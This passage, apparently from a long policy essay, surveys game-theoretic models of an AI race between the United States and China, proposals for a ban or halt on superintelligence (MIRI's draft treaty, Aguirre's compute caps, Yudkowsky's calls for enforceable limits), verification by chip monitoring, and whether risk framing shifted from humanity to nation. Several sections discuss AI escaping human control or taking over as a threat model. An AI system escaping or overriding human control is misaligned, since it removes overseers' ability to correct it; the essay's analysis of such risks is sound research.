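They add that the worse a race would be compared with joint restraint, the less certain each country has to be that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Their example uses payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intention clear.) With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees a better than one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that a ban could work even if the means of checking it were far from perfect.

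This depends on how bad it is to be the only country that holds back. If the 1 in the first table becomes −10, a country needs to be 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too, instead of 50 per cent. Being left behind would be so terrible because the rival could gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a race would be nearly as terrible, so a country loses little by holding back alone. That may be true, but it depends on the size of the dangers and does not follow from the assumption that states are rational.

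### A pause or a lasting ban

Other researchers have reached different results partly because they mean different things by restraint. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries choosing between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. They find that countries will speed up when they value being first more than they fear the risks. When they fear the risks more, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the basic model, exactly one country is certain to build AGI whatever the two choose, so they cannot choose a world without it.

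Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the option of a pause, and assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. Their formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty. The thresholds concern how much worse it would be to lose control of AI than to lose the race, measured in units of the gap between winning and losing:

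- below about 1.6 units, both countries race
- between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma
- above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does

A smaller prize for the winner lowers these thresholds. If one country is well ahead, the model also allows an outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. This possibility should concern anyone who plans to use a lead to make time for safety work.

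A government that considers foreign domination as bad as losing control of AI scores zero on this scale and races. This complicates Katzke and Futerman's argument, because the government in their example holds this view. But a pause in this model only postpones the contest, which one side still eventually loses. A lasting ban would be worth more than a pause because it would spare both countries defeat as well as catastrophe. Their argument therefore needs a ban that lasts and that countries believe will last.

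### Checking that nobody cheats

Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal secrets that help an enemy. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell military versions of a technology from civilian ones, and when a country's economy and armed forces do not depend on that technology.

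Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fails both tests, but they think a superintelligence project would pass. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no industry or army depends on it. In 2024 they expected such a project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can watch without permission. If a country kept these data centres separate from the computers that run its military AI, inspectors would learn little else. Auditors, whistle-blowers and controls built into the chips would provide further checks.

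They expect a ban to need little enforcement, because a rational government that trusted the ban would not want to break it, and the prospect of war would deter the rest. AI Frontiers suggests starting with talks between American and Chinese officials and technical experts, and perhaps later creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Other researchers have since drafted full treaties.

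The obvious objection to a ban is that a government might build superintelligence in secret, for example by putting the chips in a steelworks that already uses huge amounts of electricity. DeepSeek's success with limited hardware made this easier to imagine. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much less computing power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. If so, a ban enforced by monitoring data centres can only delay superintelligence.

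The argument depends on states being able to detect each other's superintelligence projects. If states could hide their projects, racing would be safer, because a rival cannot attack a project it doesn't know about. States also couldn't trust a ban, because they would have no way to check compliance.

Defining a superintelligence project may be even harder. Companies are approaching superintelligence by improving general-purpose models, which they sell for writing software and also use to speed up their own research, whereas Katzke and Futerman picture a separate project. A government could help these companies by approving power stations, awarding military contracts and denying chips to rivals, and could give an innocent explanation for each step. Inspectors could avoid guessing at anyone's purpose by enforcing a limit on the size of training runs or on what a model can do. That seems workable,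 but it would also hold back commercial products, so a ban would mean giving up more than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

### What the winner would win

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start by granting that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, but they later doubt it. If progress is continuous, a country may need to be 15 steps ahead rather than one, and such a lead is hard to build because rivals can copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work. Progress in robotics has been slow, so even a country with brilliant weapons designs might be unable to manufacture the weapons in time. An intelligence explosion could create a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

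Doubts that AGI would be decisive weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument as well as Aschenbrenner's. If it would not be, China has less reason to attack, and an escaped AI may be less dangerous. A critic of racing can still argue that a race for a decisive advantage is too dangerous and that a smaller advantage isn't worth the risk. The second claim is weaker, because a modest military or economic advantage might justify a modest effort to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman do not argue against such an effort. They describe the dominant view in American politics as being that the US should keep a general technological lead over China, and say only that pursuing this lead need not include a race to superintelligence.

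Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their case as a series of changes to a prisoner's dilemma. The last column below follows from their numbers.

| | Joint restraint | Racing alone | Both race | Restraint alone | Confidence in rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
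| Doubt the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Only the order of the numbers in the table is meant to be meaningful. Making a two-sided race more dangerous gives neither side a reason to stop. Doubting the prize removes the advantage of racing alone, but a country still loses nothing by racing. Only the table's last step produces a trust dilemma, and it assumes that governments can work together well enough to make joint restraint better than it was at the start.

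Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think supporters of racing have neglected the possibility that rivals could agree on safety tests, share methods of preventing misuse, or penalize reckless development enough to give careful developers the advantage. They are less sure about threats of sabotage, which might gain time or start a war. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing makes others more likely to follow.

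### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of such a race, two that arms races have always had and one that is new. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. They doubt that China is racing yet, so the United States could provoke China into racing and then lose to it.

The second danger is war. They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that governments would attack to stop a rival's project, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They worry more about other routes to war. A race leaves less time to think, so armed forces might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly did. Nobody can count AI the way inspectors count missiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan.

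A government that thinks superintelligence is fantasy will not start a war over it, but it will not take much care over safety either, so its disbelief makes loss of control more likely. Developers also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide for everyone.

The same problem affects Aschenbrenner's plan to use the time gained from a lead to make AI safer. The plan works only if the US government makes safety a goal, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

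Their most practical suggestion is that countries share what they learn about making AI safe with their rivals, which requires neither a ban nor much trust. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can share unilaterally, and doing so signals that it does not want a race. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, and a government would hesitate to hand those over.

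Agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dung co-wrote three of them, including the one by Roussel and colleagues. Two of the seven people who wrote that paper also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Not everyone who rejects racing on grounds of national interest wants a ban. Frelinger and Mueller, at RAND, want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning without trying to change the pace of progress.

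### Whose interest counts as the national interest

All these models treat a country as one person with one set of preferences. In practice, leaders make the decisions, and they may want victory more than their citizens do.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, contains a formula that shows why this matters. It gives a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of a disaster, and r the risk that the winner's AI causes one. Racing alone is then worth (1 − r)W − rD, and joint restraint is better when

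r > W / (W + D).

If citizens consider disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, their threshold is 10 per cent. A leader who fears disaster as much as they do but values victory three times as highly has a threshold of 3/(3 + 9), or 25 per cent. At a risk of 15 per cent, the citizens would want their country to join a ban they could trust, but the leader would rather race even if the rival had stopped.

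Leaders have several reasons to value victory more. A president who faces an election within four years gains from a quick success and may leave the risks to a successor. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this problem. One commenter on the post said that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might live almost forever if it came in time. The post's author doubted that officials think this way yet.

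The argument about democracy is the most vulnerable to this objection. Citizens lose if a few people gain unlimited power, but those few people do not, and they may include the person deciding whether to race. China's rulers have no liberal democracy to lose, though they might fear that whoever ran the project would overthrow them. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a leader who races for personal power is not pursuing the national interest. That is true, but legislatures and voters would still have to stop the leader, and secrecy would make that harder.

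### Confidence that alignment is solvable

Under the formula, people who agree about everything else can also disagree about racing because they estimate the risk of disaster differently. For people who consider disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, an estimated risk of 2 per cent makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, while an estimate of 20 per cent makes it a trust dilemma. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, which would bring them at least to the threshold between the two if they weighed disaster this way.

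Optimists about alignment can repeat Amodei's point that weak models teach researchers little about controlling dangerous ones. More capable models can also help with the research, so slowing AI development may slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this but point out that if a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Many safety methods also work by warning developers to stop, and a developer who can't stop for fear of losing the race gains little from the warning.

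They add that solving alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. An AI that obeys its owner can still help a dictator, and a rival can still start a war to stop it from being built. Societies might also break down under rapid change, or gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that people no longer control the outcome. So someone who expects alignment to succeed would also need to be optimistic about politics to conclude that a race is safe.

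Progress on alignment would weaken the selfish case for a ban. Loss of control is the one danger that threatens the winner of a race as well as the losers, so each advance that reduces it makes it more attractive to race while others hold back. The safety research that Rendall and colleagues want countries to share could therefore turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. That might be worth it if the research made AI safe. The worst case is research that convinces governments the problem is solved when it isn't, because they would then be less afraid to race even though the chance of disaster was the same.

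## A halt by treaty, and emergency measures in humanity's name

Katzke and Futerman argued that a ban on superintelligence would serve each country's own interest, but they left most of its terms open. People who argue from humanity's survival have been more specific. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. He and his colleagues want every country to stop trying to build it, and they accept measures at least as drastic as any Aschenbrenner proposed.

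### Yudkowsky's article in Time

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little and did not sign it. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He argued that developers would have to succeed on the first critical try, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

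He therefore wanted a worldwide halt with no end date and no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and would track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power of any training run and lower the cap as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

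Yudkowsky rejected the national framing. "Frame nothing as a conflict between national interests," he wrote, and he called anyone who talked of arms races a fool. But he also wanted the nuclear powers in the agreement to announce that they would run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. This securitizing move named the extraordinary measures, unlike the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed two months later, but its audience did not agree.

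### What he later said about force

Some readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and others said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered both charges within two days. He wrote that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that people who propose them should be honest about what that entails. He had not proposed first use of nuclear weapons. He meant that treaty members should destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He wanted members to say so in advance, because wars have started when one government misjudged what another would fight over.

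Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He argued that lawful force is meant to be predictable and avoidable, so that people can stay safe by learning the rule and obeying it. He added that attacks on AI companies or their staff are neither predictable nor avoidable, and could not work anyway because other companies and researchers would carry on.

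His example of lawful force is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he argues, the United States and China should threaten to destroy the centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but would support a strike despite that risk.

He has not always been so careful. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* recalled an interview in which he imagined the United States and China signing a treaty that provided for the use of nuclear weapons. Another quoted his retraction, in which he said he had been speaking off the cuff and apologised for the phrasing.

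North Korea is an easy case because both superpowers would be on the same side. If Russia or China stayed out of the treaty, the members would face the problem that critics raised about MAIM. A nuclear power might defy the ban, and the members would then have to start a war or admit that they would not enforce it.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous the data centre is. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and a nuclear war would kill two billion. Counting only people now alive, a strike that removed the danger would save lives on average as long as the chance of its causing that war was below

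(0.1 × 8) / 2 = 40 per cent.

If the data centre has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the highest acceptable risk of war falls to 4 per cent. Yudkowsky considers extinction close to certain, so he would accept almost any risk of war. Governments with lower estimates would accept less risk, and a strike that only delayed the project would be worth less to all of them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

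An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. At MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much fuller one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has 15 articles, each with a commentary and historical precedents. They think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

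They argue that the halt has to be global. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations):

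| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses judged safe, such as medical technology |

The upper limit was already below the compute used to train frontier models when it was written. DeepSeek had used about three times as much to train V3, and between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

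To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would locate every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it under monitoring. The owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need

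10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds,

or about a week, to reach the lower limit. They would need about two years to reach the upper one. A hidden cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be of little use for a banned training run.

Larger hidden clusters are a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. Their proposed treaty would rely partly on whistleblowers, to whom member countries would offer asylum.

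If a country or company broke the rules, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. That member would have to announce its targets and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

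A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face attack afterwards if it worked towards superintelligence.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and sketch a gradual route that begins with the United States and China exchanging information.

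### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea". They include them because a limit on computing power gets weaker as methods improve. If methods keep improving threefold each year, a training run will need 1/81 as much computing after four years, and 16 chips that once needed two years to complete a dangerous run could complete an equivalent one in nine days. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

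A sudden breakthrough could be worse because it would give little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered chips, and on more efficient AI chips. The treaty's technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

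Under the scheme proposed by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in neighbouring fields and people who used to do restricted work, and monitor where they are employed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 relevant researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They compare their scheme to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

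This part of the treaty would be the hardest to enforce. A few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different kind of AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that foreign intelligence services could miss them.

The draft may also already be out of date. It focuses on stopping the training of new models because, in 2025, existing ones did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Its commentary warns that if AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to police how existing models are used, which is more invasive. Amodei's essay of September 2026 suggests that such automation has begun, so a treaty signed now might need those controls from the start.

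### Aguirre's higher limit

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a less severe plan in *Keep the Future Human*. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants to stop people from building AI that has all three, at least until they know how to control it, and to encourage systems that lack one of them. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable general system could be safe enough if it only answered questions.

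Aguirre would start with a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the computing that goes into a model, 1,000 times MIRI's limit and more than any developer had used by early 2025. He would also cap the speed at which a model runs, at 10^20 operations a second, to keep AI from acting too fast for people to oversee. The chips could help with enforcement. A chip could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence, or be unable to connect to chips outside an approved group. The time it takes to answer a signed message could also show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

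He admits that a cap this high would probably not prevent AGI, so he adds two more controls. Companies that built systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been negligent, and their executives could be personally liable. Governments would also license the most capable systems, and developers would have to show that a system was safe before building it. Because nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, Aguirre sees liability as a quick first step while governments prepare regulation, and he would let judges order a dangerous project to stop.

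He would leave far more of the AI industry intact than MIRI would. Companies would keep building tool AI, as in Tegmark's proposal, and public and non-profit projects would build some too, so that a few firms did not control it all. National-security agencies would help secure these tools and use them for defence. He concedes that government control over computing would look much like nationalizing it, but he considers this far safer than merging the AI companies with the government, which is close to what Aschenbrenner expects.

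Aguirre also appeals to governments' own interests. He points out that if humanity lost control to AI, the American government would lose control of the United States and the Communist Party would lose control of China. He expects the two countries to decide separately not to build superintelligence, and then to make an agreement so that each can be sure the other won't build it. His plan is easier to start than MIRI's, because one country can pass its liability and licensing laws alone. It is also riskier, because it lets developers go well past the largest models of early 2025 and trusts regulators to recognise AGI before someone builds it.

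### Who speaks for humanity

Nathan Sears gave this position a theoretical basis in 2020, in the essay that proposed "existential security". He compared national security with human security and argued that security studies had no framework for threats to humanity as a whole. Weapons could now destroy the whole planet, but protection was still organised by nation. He kept the Copenhagen School's logic but made humankind, rather than the state, the thing to be protected.

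Hobson and Corry accept that this mismatch exists, but they fear that emergency measures in humanity's name would extend the power of already strong states. They point out that Western powers have often justified wars as a defence of human life, and that earlier appeals to humanity and civilisation excluded people whom colonisers called savages. Talk of a single humanity can also hide that some groups create most of a danger while others are more exposed to it.

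Hobson and Corry were writing about existential risks in general, two years before MIRI's draft, but the draft is a concrete example of what worried them. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, would be the only initial members of the draft's Executive Council. Amendments would need only the council's consent, so other member countries could be bound by rules they had not accepted. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a medium-sized training run in Brazil or India.

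Supporters of a treaty can reply that countries would consent to it. Members would get benefits in return, chiefly the right to keep and buy AI chips. But a country that refused could lose its supply of chips, face sanctions and, if it worked towards superintelligence, be attacked. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that a threat against the rest would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of his article on the Effective Altruism Forum, approved of that attack but answered that it was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. The commenter added that even without such an agreement, nuclear weapons had spread less than many experts feared. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter,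 but they stretch it to cover a project that might be years from harming anyone.

Supporters can also point out that the limits on training would be the same for every country, including the United States, which would have to give up its lead. This improves on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. But the draft does not enforce the rules equally. A surprise inspection needs the consent of every council member, so either superpower could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the treaty or attacked someone without good reason. Between the two superpowers, the treaty would therefore depend on something close to MAIM. If China cheated, the United States would have to rely on its own spies and, in the end, on its own sabotage or missiles.

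The most distinctive reply is that the threat comes from a technology, not an enemy. Nobody has to hate or defeat China to want superintelligence stopped, and a Chinese official can support a halt for the same reason as an American one. The argument for a ban therefore doesn't depend on rivalry, but enforcement can still involve an adversary, because any data centre that treaty members bomb would belong to somebody. Under the draft treaty, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, which the preamble says would kill everyone. A government that exceeds the limits for commercial reasons would therefore be treated as a danger to humanity.

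A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that state force is often unpredictable, because governments make exceptions to their own rules. The objection also applies to the draft, since any member could attack on evidence it considered credible, and the council would review the attack only afterwards.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They answer that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because on the current path between one and ten people might end up controlling it. That is a good reply to anyone who would let the race continue, but a weaker one to someone who prefers a milder agreement such as Aguirre's, which also aims to prevent superintelligence, with less surveillance. Yudkowsky adds that controls on nuclear technology did not require a world dictatorship, and that hardly anyone wants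 to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. He is right about most people, but thousands of AI researchers would feel the treaty's effects every day.

### The measures compared

Supporters of a halt ask for some of the same things as Aschenbrenner and the authors of MAIM.

| Measure | To protect the nation | To halt superintelligence (MIRI's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Labs hide their weights and methods from rival states | Developers show their code and data to foreign inspectors; dangerous discoveries stay secret from the public |
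| Surveillance | Employers vet and monitor staff on secret projects | Governments monitor large chip clusters, and researchers in and near restricted fields |
| Force | States threaten to sabotage or attack a rival's project | Members may sabotage or attack any project that breaks the limits |
| Limits on research | Work continues, but in secret | The most dangerous work stops everywhere |
| Who decides | The president and officials, in Aschenbrenner's Project | The United States and China, each with a veto |

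The Project's secrecy is a different kind of restriction from the treaty's limits on research. The treaty has to let Chinese officials read some of the American training code that the Project has to keep from Chinese agents, so SL5 security would have to allow for inspections. A researcher outside the Project might see less difference, since under either plan the government could stop outsiders from training frontier models.

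Surveillance under the treaty would differ from surveillance in a secret project mostly in purpose, but it would also reach further. People who join a secret project agree to let their employer watch them, whereas under the treaty an engineer who had left AI years earlier might have to explain a new job to officials from two governments.

Force would also look the same to people in the targeted building under any of these plans, but the plans differ in what a country gets if it gives in. A country that abandons its project under the treaty faces rivals that have also had to stop, while one that yields to the Project faces a rival with superintelligence. MAIM falls somewhere between the two, since Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual threats will lead to mutual restraint. The treaty has this advantage only as long as the United States and China obey limits that nobody else can enforce on them.

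For Americans and Chinese, a shared veto is fundamentally different from rule by one side, because neither government could use the arrangement against the other without breaking it. People in other countries would be subject to two powerful governments instead of one. Either government could also keep the halt in force indefinitely, because the council can relax the limits only if both agree. The draft suggests conditions for ending the emergency but gives no other country a vote on whether they have been met.

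## Has the thing to be protected changed from humanity to the nation?

In March 2023 Yudkowsky said that nobody should frame AI as a conflict between national interests. Two years later Dan Hendrycks, whose center had published the statement on extinction, took a different approach. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the world needed a plan like the nuclear strategies nations once developed "to secure their survival". Critics say that authors like these have switched from protecting humanity to protecting one country. Comparing the texts is the way to check this claim, because it is about what people wrote.

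### Four tests

An author who warns of a danger has to say who is in danger, what threatens them, who must act and what would count as success. A change from protecting humanity to protecting the nation would show in who is in danger and what counts as success. The threat and who must act can change even if the author still wants to protect humanity. For example, an author who fears for everyone may appeal to the American president, who has more power to act than most people.

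The table runs from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* to RAND's September 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Clark (2026) summarised in *Import AI 473*. Amodei has two rows because his answers changed.

| Text | Who is in danger | What endangers them | Who must act | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Everyone | AI | Unspecified, but the priority is "global" | A lower risk of extinction |
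| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | The free world, and at times all of humanity | China above all; also rogue states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI | The US government, with its allies | The allies win with time to spare and enforce safety rules on everyone else |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Democracies | Autocracies with powerful AI | A coalition of democracies | A permanent victory for democracy |
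| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Every state | A rival's superintelligence, controlled or not; terrorists | The great powers, by deterring one another | No state dominates, and nobody loses control of AI |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Everyone, and democracies in particular | AI that escapes control; autocracies | AI companies and democracies, then autocracies too | Progress slow enough for safety work to keep up |
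| Freedom of Action, 2026 | The United States and humanity | Dangerous AI and rival states | The US government | American advantage and human survival |

None of these authors is concerned only with the United States. Aschenbrenner and Amodei are concerned with a group of democracies, and Hendrycks and his co-authors with any state that might face a rival's superintelligence. The clearest difference from the 2023 statement is that its signatories named no enemy, while the later authors fear foreign governments as well as AI.

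Aschenbrenner is the hardest to classify. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", but also that humanity barely avoided destroying itself in the Cold War. He thinks the greatest existential risk from AGI is that people will use it to invent new means of mass death. In *The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he doubts that anyone should stake "the lives of every American" on the labs' promises about safety. A safety failure would endanger people everywhere, yet he mentions only Americans. One phrase is weak evidence, but it suggests a focus on the nation even when the threat is not a foreign enemy.

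### A strategy with two purposes

*Freedom of Action* says the United States should be able to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage and ensure humanity's survival with agency". "Agency" presumably means that people would still decide their own future. The paper's title mentions only the geopolitical advantage.

Because so much about superintelligence is unknown, they recommend spending money now to keep many options open. The government would invest in AI safety, in ways to monitor AI projects and verify agreements, in modernising the national-security agencies, and in preparing citizens, firms and officials for disruption. Clark lists seven strategies that the country might later need:

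- Dominance: the United States leads in AI and suppresses other countries' projects.
- Co-development: a consortium that includes China builds safe superintelligence, with pooled computing power and shared governance.
- Preparedness: countries coordinate informally, release AI in phases and get ready to recover from accidents.
- Moratorium: a global halt above set thresholds, which governments can verify.
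- Deterrence: the United States halts its own frontier development above set thresholds and prevents foreign projects, destroying them if necessary.
- Continuity of society: if everything else fails, the United States builds scattered, self-sustaining settlements so that some people survive with control over their lives.
- Acceleration: markets and competition make AI safer as developers try to make it useful.

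The choice among them depends on how soon AI becomes too dangerous, whether people and AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, and whether governments can suppress AI projects by controlling technology.

These are all questions of fact, and a president who knew every answer might still have to choose between the strategy's two purposes. Dominance would do most for American advantage, while a moratorium would give up much of the American lead to make everyone safer. Keeping both options open is reasonable while the facts are unclear, but it postpones that choice, and the statement of purpose does not specify which of the two should take priority.

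Another RAND paper, *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), does rank the interests of humanity and the nation. Cibralic borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the reason to prevent suffering, and reasons that depend on a person's role, such as a leader's duty to protect their own citizens. Cibralic argues that leaders should first rule out strategies that carry too great a risk of irreversible catastrophe, and pursue the national interest only among those that remain.

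Cibralic's rule puts humanity first by excluding any strategy whose chance of global catastrophe exceeds a set limit, however much it would help the United States. If the limit were 2 per cent, a strategy with a 5 per cent chance would be excluded. A leader who instead weighed avoiding catastrophe against national advantage would accept that strategy if the advantage were large enough. But somebody has to set the limit, and people who disagree about the danger from AI will also disagree about which strategies exceed it.

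RAND researchers have emphasised the nation in some papers and the world in others within a few months, so their work does not show a steady move towards the nation. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the central question of RAND's AGI programme, which started in December 2023, as how the US government should respond. In March 2026, Predd, Baker and colleagues called in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* for a "global security architecture" that would keep competing powers stable enough to build a good future with AI.

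### What word counts can show

Futerman supported his reading of *Situational Awareness* by counting words. He found "national security" 31 times, "humanity" 6 times and "existential" 7 times. Only one use of "existential" clearly referred to the risk AGI poses to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China.

These numbers are good evidence of what Aschenbrenner emphasised but weaker evidence of whom he wanted to protect, because writers can express the same concern in different words. *The Free World Must Prevail* also contains "mankind" and "self-destruction", which a search for "humanity" misses. The 2023 statement is clearly about protecting humanity but does not contain the word.

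"National security" can also refer to who acts rather than who is in danger. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner writes "national security state" at least five times, meaning the government's military and intelligence agencies. Excluding those five uses, "national security" appears 26 times in the whole work, more than four times as often as "humanity", so Futerman's general point still holds.

Counts from one text cannot show a change. To show one, Futerman would have needed similar counts from Aschenbrenner's earlier writing, or from many authors before and after 2024. Besides the counts, Futerman noted that when Aschenbrenner finally mentions a duty to "all of humanity", he puts the free world first.

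### A comparison of 25 texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) compared more authors. They collected 25 "speech acts" from American government bodies, scientific and technical organisations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and The New York Times. Using text-analysis software, they labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization". They counted how often each code appeared, noted which codes appeared together, and then interpreted the passages in context.

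They looked at whether each author wanted to protect a nation or humanity, and whether the author described a threat or a risk. The second distinction is close to Hobson and Corry's, in which a threat, often from a known enemy, justifies exceptional measures, while a risk calls for precautions such as regulation.

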